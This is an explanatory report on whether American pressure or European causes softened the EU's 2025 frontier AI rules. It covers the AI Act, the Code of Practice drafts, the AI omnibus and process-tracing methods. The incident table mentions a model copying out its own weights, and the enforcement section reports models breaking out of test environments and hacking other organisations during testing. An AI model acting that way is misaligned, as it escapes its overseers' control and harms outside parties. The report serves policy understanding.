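# Did American pressure or European causes weaken the EU's frontier AI rules in 2025?

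## What are the EU's frontier AI rules, and who decides them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages over the following years. One branch of the Act covers AI systems used in sensitive settings, such as courtrooms, and the other covers the large models underneath products such as ChatGPT. In 2025 the EU softened some of its detailed rules for the most capable of these models and proposed to postpone other parts of the Act. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes the Trump administration, which took office that January, as firmly opposed to the EU's approach. American pressure is therefore an obvious possible cause of the changes, but not the only one. The softened rules are in a voluntary Code of Practice, the rules the EU proposed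 to postpone are in the Act itself, and different people write and approve the two texts.

### Systems and models

An AI system, such as ChatGPT, is a working tool that infers an output from an input. A general-purpose AI model, such as the GPT model inside ChatGPT, is a component that can do many different jobs and that companies build into tools. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, treats this distinction as the Act's basic division.

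An AI system counts as "high-risk" if its use falls within the sensitive fields listed in an annex to the Act, such as biometrics and the administration of justice. It also counts if it is a safety component in a product that already needs an outside check under EU product law, as certain medical devices do. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage their risks, meet quality criteria for training data, keep technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the legal requirements. These duties start in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products, under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU known as the AI omnibus.

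The first draft of the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them as generative AI spread, according to the scholarly introduction *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* provides a rougher test, under which a model that generates language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, abbreviated FLOP).

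According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of such models ("providers" in the Act) must document how they trained and tested them, give useful information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

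The frontier rules start from systemic risk, which roughly means a risk that comes from the high-impact capabilities of the strongest models and that can spread at scale, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives two examples: a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and loss of control over the model itself.

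Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so lawmakers chose training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations), a hundred times the approximate threshold for a general-purpose model. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that a handful of companies were developing models of this class.

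Those companies have four duties beyond the general ones. Under *Article 55* of the Act, they must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Here, "frontier AI rules" means these four duties and the part of the Code that details them.

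Two features of the EU's rules for general-purpose models matter when assessing foreign pressure. First, the rules apply to developers wherever they have their headquarters, as the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so an American company that puts a model on the EU market has the same duties as a French one. Second, the Commission alone supervises these models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems, so a model developer with a complaint has only one regulator to argue with.

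### Why the detail went into a Code

The four extra duties are worded briefly. Article 55 calls for evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". That wording leaves open who should run the tests, how many are enough, and how long before release they should happen.

For most products, the EU fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical documents from European standards bodies. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, and standards take years to write, but the Act's duties for these models were to apply from 2 August 2025. Lawmakers therefore provided for a code of practice that developers may rely on until there is a standard. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose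 AI Code of Practice* (2024) set a nine-month timetable for the whole drafting process.

The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission (the EU's executive), was responsible for the Code, but independent experts drafted it. The office ran an open call in July 2024 and hosted a first plenary on 30 September. The nearly 1,000 participants were developers, companies that use their models, industry associations, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Marcelin and Apraxine give nearly 1,400 for the first round, so the figure depends on who is counted. The participants split into four working groups chaired by the experts, who numbered 13 according to the announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

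The AI Office picked these chairs and vice-chairs from applicants. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, led the group on technical risk mitigation. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* also names the law professor Alexander Peukert and the governance specialist Marietje Schaake. It reports that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the group leaders' international expertise.

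In each round of drafting, the chairs published a text, participants commented in meetings or in writing, and the chairs revised it. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, although they made up only about 4% of the participants according to IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, an opinion piece that argued for giving them a larger role.

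Participants had until 30 March 2025 to comment in writing on the third draft. The legal deadline of 2 May passed without a Code, and the public saw no new text until the final version on 10 July. The chairs were still revising during those more than three months, which are the least visible stretch of the process. Anyone who wants to know why a particular sentence changed has to rely largely on the third draft and the final text.

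### Approval, and what a signature does

Before anyone could use the finished Code, the AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, had to judge whether it adequately covered the Act's duties. The European Parliament had no vote. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission and the Board endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties took effect.

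At that time the Commission could also take the stronger step of approving the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision that puts an existing law into practice. This would have given the Code general validity across the EU, but national experts sitting in committee could have blocked it by a qualified majority. The AI omnibus has since removed this option. The Commission now assesses such codes itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

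The Code is not law, so a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule, but signing has advantages. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and to treat those who have not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the law, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with those in the Code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and developers can sign individual chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to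 sign.

This makes the effect of a softer Code somewhat hard to determine. Article 55 stayed the same whatever the chairs removed from the Code, and the Commission could in principle still hold a developer to it. In practice, the Commission checks whether signatories follow the Code and asks other developers to compare their own measures with it, so a requirement removed from the Code probably disappears from most companies' compliance plans too.

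### How the Act itself changes

Amending the Act requires another EU law, which only the Commission can propose. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each can change the proposal, and it becomes law only if both accept the same text.

The AI omnibus took this route, starting with the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025. Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compiles the line-by-line comments and drafting suggestions that 21 governments had sent in by early March 2026. The member states' ambassadors confirmed a compromise with Parliament on 13 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council voted on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus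 on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the law's changes as the first formal amendments to the Act.

The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a measure that it adopts alone and that Parliament or the Council can block but not amend. Raising the threshold would release some models from the presumption without new legislation. The Commission describes the threshold as under review, but it was still 10^25 in the official text as of 27 July 2026.

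### Who can reach which text

The two main procedures are open to different people at different moments.

| Who | Way into the Code | Way into an amendment of the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Parliament | Can question the chairs; no vote | Amends and votes |
| EU governments | Meet the chairs through the AI Board, which also judges the final text | Amend and vote in the Council |
| Developers, American or European | Working groups, written comments, workshops with the chairs | Lobby the Commission, members of Parliament and governments |
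| Other European companies | Working groups and written comments | Lobby the same three, including a home government with a vote |
| Foreign governments | Observer places for public bodies that the AI Office invites | No seat; must persuade someone who has one |

To remove a sentence from the Code, a developer had to convince a few independent experts in meetings the AI Office had invited it to. To change a date in the Act, it would need the Commission to propose the change and majorities in two institutions to accept it. Most European manufacturers and banks, by contrast, build no frontier models and had little at stake in the Code's safety chapter. But they sell or use high-risk systems, and their own governments vote on the Act, which covers those systems.

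The United States has no vote in either procedure. Its most direct way to influence them is through the Commission, which houses the AI Office, alone can propose amendments, and also negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU. The same officials can therefore end up handling both an American tariff threat and a European decision about AI. This makes it possible to apply pressure, but is not evidence that anyone did.

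### Five explanations

People who followed these events have offered five explanations for why the rules became softer. Several could be true at once, and the explanation for the Code may differ from the one for the Act.

1. The US government forced the change: European officials gave way because the Trump administration threatened to make the rules costly for Europe, or because they expected it to.
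2. American developers lobbied for it, with companies such as Google and Meta, whose executives warned in public that the rules would slow AI in Europe, persuading the drafters to ask less of them.
3. European companies and governments wanted it, among them the chief executives who in July 2025 called for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act.
4. The EU had already decided to regulate less in order to grow faster, a programme associated with the September 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister.
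5. Drafting did it: a small group of experts who had to turn broad legal duties into workable measures, with about 1,000 participants pulling in different directions, would have cut and blurred some of their early demands under any political conditions.

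## Which rules became weaker in 2025, and which did not?

All five explanations assume that the EU's rules became weaker, but among the frontier AI rules this is true only of some passages in the Code of Practice, not of the Act itself. The Act's four duties for models with systemic risk have the same wording as in 2024 and took effect on the planned date. The large postponement in the AI omnibus applies to high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and AI in medical devices.

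The table lists the main texts in order. Its last column covers only the frontier AI rules, so a change that matters a great deal to medical device makers can still be marked "kept".

| Date | Text | Main content | Frontier AI rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Code, first draft | The chairs' first proposals | Starting point |
| 19 December 2024 | Code, second draft | Clarifications and added detail | No clear weakening |
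| 11 March 2025 | Code, third draft | Refined measures; discrimination becomes an optional risk to assess | Weakened on that point |
| 10 July 2025 | Code, final version | Less public transparency and looser risk assessment, according to critics; stricter copyright chapter | Weakened in part |
| July 2025 | Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | Explain which models and companies the duties cover | Kept |
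| 19 November 2025 | AI omnibus, as proposed | Delay of the high-risk rules | Duties kept |
| 8 July 2026 | AI omnibus, as adopted | Fixed new dates for high-risk rules, new bans, wider powers for the AI Office | Duties kept, supervisor strengthened |
| 20 July 2026 | Commission regulation on evaluations and fines | Access to models, interim measures | Enforcement strengthened |

### How the Code changed between drafts

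The chairs' notes give little sign of a retreat on safety in the early drafts. At the start of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they described their work as clarifying, adding detail and "refining our approach to proportionality". In the Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they said they had refined the measures and kept the Code's objectives. But drafters have little reason to advertise a concession, and "proportionality" could describe a real loosening of the rules.

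Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that a group of members of the European Parliament had complained about the final version in a letter. The group included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. They alleged that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute, and that the provisions on assessing and mitigating risk had been weakened.

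These politicians had a law to defend, so their word alone would be weak evidence. However, the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wanted a lighter Code, also described the safety and security measures as streamlined, though it still considered the whole Code too prescriptive. Because two sides that wanted opposite things agreed that the safety measures had become lighter, they probably had, but neither side showed by how much.

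The copyright chapter, by contrast, became stricter. Under the third draft, developers would have committed only to "best efforts" on several points, but the final text made these commitments unqualified, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *The final general purpose AI code of practice*. The trade group complained about this chapter too. Copyright duties apply to all general-purpose models, so they are not part of the frontier AI rules, but the change shows that the last round of drafting did not weaken the whole code. The European Commission describes the three chapters as separately authored, which may partly explain the difference.

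### What the final safety chapter still requires

The safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) remains demanding. Its ten commitments cover a model from development to the reporting of accidents.

A developer that signs starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it will find and limit systemic risks. For each risk, the framework normally defines "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of dangerous capability. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached, and the developer estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

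The developer carries out a full risk assessment before releasing a model. It draws up its own list of possible systemic risks and adds those the Code specifies for every developer. For each risk, it runs state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. It also works out how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. It then compares the results with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities.

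The developer may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. This is probably the strictest rule in the chapter. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the risk tiers and decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The developer must justify both decisions to the AI Office, but doesn't need the office's approval before release.

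The developer puts the justification in a Model Report, which the AI Office should have by the day of release. The report includes all evaluation results that help in understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes the conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The developer must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

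A developer must have outside evaluators test a model before release unless it shows that it meets one of two exceptions. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed assessment. It may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to the agreed conditions, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

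Security duties cover theft of the model by outsiders and by the developer's own staff. A model is exempt from them if it is less capable than one anybody can download.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm, and start when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
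| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Most of this information goes to the AI Office, not the public. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. A developer could read "necessary" narrowly, so the parliamentarians' complaint about transparency is understandable.

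Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The 2024 Act contains no risk tiers and sets no fixed number of days for these reports. A developer that followed only the brief wording of Article 55 could plausibly do less than a signatory to the softened Code. The Code was weaker than some people wanted, and on some points weaker than its earlier drafts, but it added a great deal of detail to the law.

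### What lawmakers had already settled in 2024

Some apparent concessions of 2025 were made earlier. The best example is the year in which developers had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and as SCL explains, they became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will be enforceable in 2027 for models that were already on the market. Lawmakers wrote this timetable into the Act in the first half of 2024, before the American election, so it was not a result of American pressure in 2025.

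The same goes for the voluntary status of the Code and the lighter documentation rules for open models without systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpreted terms in the Act but could not remove a legal duty. The Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but it had never become law.

The Commission showed real leniency in 2025 when it promised to be patient with signatories that were still putting the Code into practice. The promise probably made little difference in the first year, because the Commission had no power to fine model developers then.

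Technology businesses and their customers also asked the Commission to delay the Act. In July 2025 it said it would not do so for the time being, Andrews reported. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, but four months later it proposed delaying those for high-risk systems.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, a delay of 16 months. It delays the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products by one year, to August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were not ready on time.

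The omnibus also lightens or narrows some high-risk rules. AI that only assists users or makes a product more convenient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Of twelve product sectors, only machinery moves from the Act's main high-risk regime to its own product law.

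A less prominent passage confirms that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. For long-lived products, this could matter as much as the delay.

The law became stricter in one area. Parliament and the governments added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) attributes the ban to the wave of sexual deepfakes that users made with xAI's chatbot Grok the previous winter. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*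 (The Brussels Times, 2026).

The omnibus left the rules that matter most to frontier developers unchanged. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, which include the rules for classifying a model as one with systemic risk, the documentation and copyright duties, and the four extra duties for the most capable models. The amendment to Article 56 concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice, and the Commission now has to publish its assessment.

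This fits Caroli's judgement that the Act's core requirements remain "substantively unchanged". Parliament passed the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and its press release, *AI Act* (2026), also describes the main provisions as maintained. Parliament had an interest in describing its own law that way, but the legal text supports the description for the duties of model developers. The description is less accurate for companies with high-risk systems, because their duties start 16 months late and give no protection until then.

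The omnibus also gives the AI Office more AI systems to supervise. The office is now the only supervisor of an AI system when one company or corporate group built both the system and its underlying model, as with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems within the very large online platforms and search engines regulated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise some areas, such as AI in regulated products and in the courts.

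Within this area, AI Office officials can enter business premises and examine a company's books and data. They can also make a company that breaks the rules pay for the investigation. Under the new Article 75c, the office must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company has broken the rules.

These new powers apply to AI systems. The 2024 Act had already given the Commission exclusive authority over the models themselves, so the omnibus did not create the supervision of frontier models. The change is also partly a simplification, since companies may welcome a single regulator in place of many national ones. The law provides for "adequate resources" for the office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. Still, a legislature that wanted to relieve large American developers would be unlikely to give their European supervisor wider powers.

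### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as the 2024 Act had scheduled. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office was due to gain 38 staff, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, carried by KIRO 7. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

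The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details how the evaluations work. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights and source code, even beyond what the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

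In late August the AI Office used its investigatory powers for the first time by sending developers formal requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. Some developers, including those of some of the world's most advanced models, received questions about safety, security, external evaluation of models and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content received another set of questions. If the replies are inadequate, the office can then evaluate a model itself.

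Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, instead links the figure of more than 30 companies to safety and security, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about the frontier AI rules. The Commission was reviewing the replies on 11 October. A request for information does not establish that a company has broken the law.

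The questions cover external evaluation, so the Commission can evidently still ask about it even though the Code had become more flexible on the subject. The Commission's promise to judge signatories by the Code suggests that it would not penalise one for using the Code's exceptions.

This enforcement shows that the 2024 duties survived in a usable form, but it doesn't prove that the Commission had stood firm all along. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German technology site Heise, reports that the requests followed several incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. Without those events, the Commission might have used its new powers more timidly.

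### Two changes that may have different causes

The EU therefore weakened parts of the Code but did not weaken Articles 51 to 55 of the Act. People who say the EU weakened its frontier AI rules often have the omnibus in mind. The omnibus delayed a large part of the AI Act, but that part covers other products and mostly other companies.

The two changes also came about differently. The chairs made the last revisions to the Code out of public view. In their letter, the members of Parliament complained that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament. If so, the developers had an unusually good opportunity to influence the wording, though this doesn't show that they succeeded.

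The omnibus went through almost eight months of public legislation, and it most benefited companies that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European. So evidence about what caused the omnibus can be almost useless for explaining the changes to the Code, and vice versa. If a German manufacturer persuaded its government to support a delay, that would not explain why a sentence about public transparency disappeared from the Code. Likewise, an American threat against the Code would not explain why medical devices got another year.

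An explanation also has to account for the rules that did not become weaker. If American pressure was strong enough to get the Code rewritten, it is odd that the legal duties behind the Code began on time and that the omnibus left them unchanged. Perhaps the pressure was weak, or the Commission gave way only where it could do so without a vote. The competitiveness agenda has trouble explaining this too. A general wish to regulate less should also have weakened the frontier duties, unless European governments saw little to gain from relaxing rules that few European companies have to follow.

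## What evidence could tell one cause from another?

All five explanations predict that the EU's rules would become softer, so the softening itself doesn't favor any of them. Telling them apart requires evidence that is likely if one explanation is true and unlikely if another is. Political scientists call the search for such evidence process tracing. They take a single case, work out what traces each possible cause would have left, and look for those traces. The method suits this question because the EU wrote its Code of Practice only once, so there is no version written in 2025 under a different American president to compare it with.

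Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, insists that a researcher needs good snapshots of a series of moments before explaining what drove the change. For the Code, the published drafts serve as those snapshots, though there is a gap between the last draft and the final version.

### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of an explanation in the 1990s. Collier sorts them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. The table applies the tests to an invented claim that a foreign government's threat made the drafters of a code delete a clause.

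| Test | Invented evidence | If it turns up | If it is false or missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | The government had criticised the clause in public | The claim is slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The drafters knew of the threat before they deleted the clause | The claim survives, and its rivals are somewhat weaker | The claim is out |
| Smoking gun | An internal note proposes the deletion as a way to avoid a tariff | The claim has strong support | The claim is somewhat weaker but survives |
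| Doubly decisive | A complete and honest record of the decision names the threat as the only reason | The claim is established and its rivals are out | The claim is out |

People tend to overrate passing a hoop test, which shows only that an explanation is still possible. Collier illustrates the test with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the killing of a racehorse trainer. One suspect carried a possible murder weapon, which shows only that he could have done it. Likewise, evidence that officials knew about an American threat shows only that it could have influenced them, since they may have ignored it.

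Experts who tidy up a text for routine reasons leave few obvious traces, so the case that ordinary drafting weakened the rules depends heavily on ruling out other causes. That works only if the list of possible causes is complete and the others really have been ruled out.

Doubly decisive evidence is rare in social science. Collier acknowledges that the labels also depend on what the researcher assumes, so the same clue can count as a hoop or only a straw. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue for dropping the labels and asking how strongly the evidence supports an explanation.

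### From tests to odds

Their alternative is Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for updating a belief. Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015) had already introduced many political scientists to it in an appendix. For two rival explanations, it has a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one explanation seems than the other before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If someone thinks two explanations are equally probable, and then finds evidence three times as probable under the first, the posterior odds are 3 to 1 in favor of the first.

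Evidence for one cause has to be weighed against a specific rival cause. Fairfield and Charman use the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, a document could be strong evidence against ordinary drafting as the cause but hardly count against company lobbying.

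In an invented example, several companies ask the drafters of a code in January to delete a clause that would make them publish test results. The February draft still contains the clause. In March, a foreign government writes to the drafters to ask for the same deletion, and the May draft omits the clause.

The letter may have changed the drafters' minds, or the companies may have already persuaded them, in which case the letter made no difference. If the two explanations seem equally probable at first, the prior odds are 1 to 1.

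If the letter changed the drafters' minds, the clause would still be there in February and would probably be gone by May. The chance of that sequence is perhaps 90%, since the drafters might have needed longer. If the companies persuaded them, the clause might already have been gone in February, but a few weeks is a short time to revise a text, so the observed sequence still had perhaps an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.13, which raises the probability that the letter was responsible from 50% to 53%.

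The timing is therefore very weak evidence for either explanation, because we would expect it under both. It doesn't settle disagreements either, since a sceptic who first gave the letter explanation a 25% probability would end at about 27%, roughly as far from the first person as before.

Now suppose the letter also asked for the deletion of a second clause, which no company had mentioned, and the drafters deleted it too. The chance of that might be 60% if they were giving way to the letter and 10% if they weren't, since they could have cut the clause for their own reasons. The deletion is six times as likely if they were giving way, so the probability that the letter was responsible rises from 53% to about 87%.

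Suppose instead that somebody finds a note from February showing that the drafters had already agreed to delete the first clause. The chance of finding such a note might be 20% if the companies were responsible, but 1% if the letter was, because the drafters would then have had to change their minds twice. The probability that the letter was responsible would fall from 53% to about 5%. Evidence that is unlikely under both explanations can still be very informative if it is much less likely under one than the other.

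Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The timing in the example comes to about half a decibel. The statistician I. J. Good thought that one decibel, the step from even odds to about 5 to 4, was the smallest change in belief that people can reliably judge. Fairfield and Charman suggest that decisive evidence needs about 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. By this standard, many alleged smoking guns are not decisive. They point out that Bennett's illustration of a smoking gun, in which the evidence has a probability of 20% under one hypothesis and 5% under the other, comes to only 6 decibels.

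They also warn that such numbers are partly arbitrary when the evidence is qualitative. Nobody could defend a precise figure for how likely the Commission was to revise a particular sentence of the Code. But an analyst can often tell whether a ratio is close to 1 or far from it, and a reader who disagrees can say which probability looks wrong.

### Statements and repeated stories

Much of the evidence about the EU's decisions is what people said about them. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating such evidence as "this person said X" rather than as X itself. A Commission official who gave in to an American threat would have good reason to deny it, so a denial is about as likely whether or not the official gave in (a likelihood ratio near 1). An embarrassing admission is stronger evidence, because people seldom invent those.

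Lobbyists also have reasons to misstate their influence. Dür (2008) notes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that associations may exaggerate it to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. On European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the campaign groups' power.

Several reports of the same event may also provide little more evidence than one. If a newspaper reports a threat made in a letter and an official later tells an interviewer the same story, the official may have read it in the newspaper. The second report then adds less than one from someone who had seen the letter. Strictly, the probability given to each new piece of evidence should take account of the evidence already counted.

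### Comparing demands with results

Another way to study influence, called preference attainment, is to ignore the process and check who got what they wanted. Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, used software to place interest groups' positions and policy texts on a common scale. She compared the Commission's proposal before consultation with the version it adopted afterwards, and counted a group as a winner if the text had moved towards its position. Vannoni and Dür (2017), in *Studying Preference Attainment Using Spatial Models*, say this approach has come to dominate research on lobbying.

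Comparing a company's position with the draft and final texts can pick up influence that nobody saw, such as a private phone call. If a draft requires ten outside tests, a company wants none and the final text requires four, the text has moved towards the company's position, whatever happened behind the scenes.

But others may have wanted the same thing. If an American company, a French company and the US government all ask for fewer tests, all three get the same score, and the score doesn't show whose request mattered. This is the most serious problem with applying the score to the frontier AI rules, because the US government and American developers could be expected to object to many of the same duties. The score also doesn't show whether any request mattered. The drafters may already have decided that ten tests were impractical, in which case a company that asked for fewer gets the top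 score for a change that would have happened anyway.

Companies also ask for more than they expect to get. A company that would be content with five tests may demand none. If the final text requires five, the company will appear to have won only half of what it asked for, even though it got everything it wanted. Dür warns that even interviews tend to reveal these strategic positions instead of real preferences. Demands also differ in importance, so a group that loses on 80% of its requests may have won every one it cared about.

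The method is particularly unreliable for actors with extreme positions. Dür describes a study of the 1992 UN climate convention which found that the United States had much less influence than the EU or Japan. He suspects the method was to blame, because it measured how close each government's position was to the result, not how far each government had moved the result. A government that wants the EU to abandon its AI rules entirely could likewise end up far from its goal and still have changed the rules more than anyone else. The method can also miss influence when groups lobby against each other, because a group that ends up with a worse text than it started with may have prevented an even worse one.

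The choice of baseline can also reverse a judgment about whether lobbying succeeded. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, found that assessments of success depend on whether researchers consider the "reversion point", or what would apply without a new decision. The delay in the AI omnibus is a gain for companies that sell high-risk systems, since the rules would otherwise have started on time. The softened Code is a gain for developers compared with the third draft, but could count as a loss compared with having only Article 55 to follow.

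Dür thinks preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing tends to underestimate it, because a researcher who can't document every step may wrongly conclude that there was no influence. He recommends combining the two methods but concedes there is no obvious rule for what to do when their results conflict.

### Why timing misleads

Arguments about American pressure often rest on dates. One side points out that a rule became weaker after a threat, and the other that the EU had planned the change before any threat. By itself, neither observation is strong evidence of the cause.

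The second argument fails if the change was an anticipatory concession, which officials make to avoid pressure they expect. Dür's example is farm policy, where the Commission is likely to consider how the farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. The lobbies may then do very little, because they already have what they wanted. If EU officials softened a clause because they expected the US government to object, there would be no American letter asking for the change, and the concession would come before the threat or prevent it.

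Officials may have softened the rules because they expected American pressure. This explanation is realistic, but it can fit any sequence of events, because a change made before the pressure can be attributed to anticipation and a later one to the pressure itself. To make it testable, we can require that officials had reason to expect pressure by the time they decided, and that they softened the parts they expected Washington to object to. A change they settled before Donald Trump's election in November 2024 is much harder to explain this way, though they could have been preparing for his victory.

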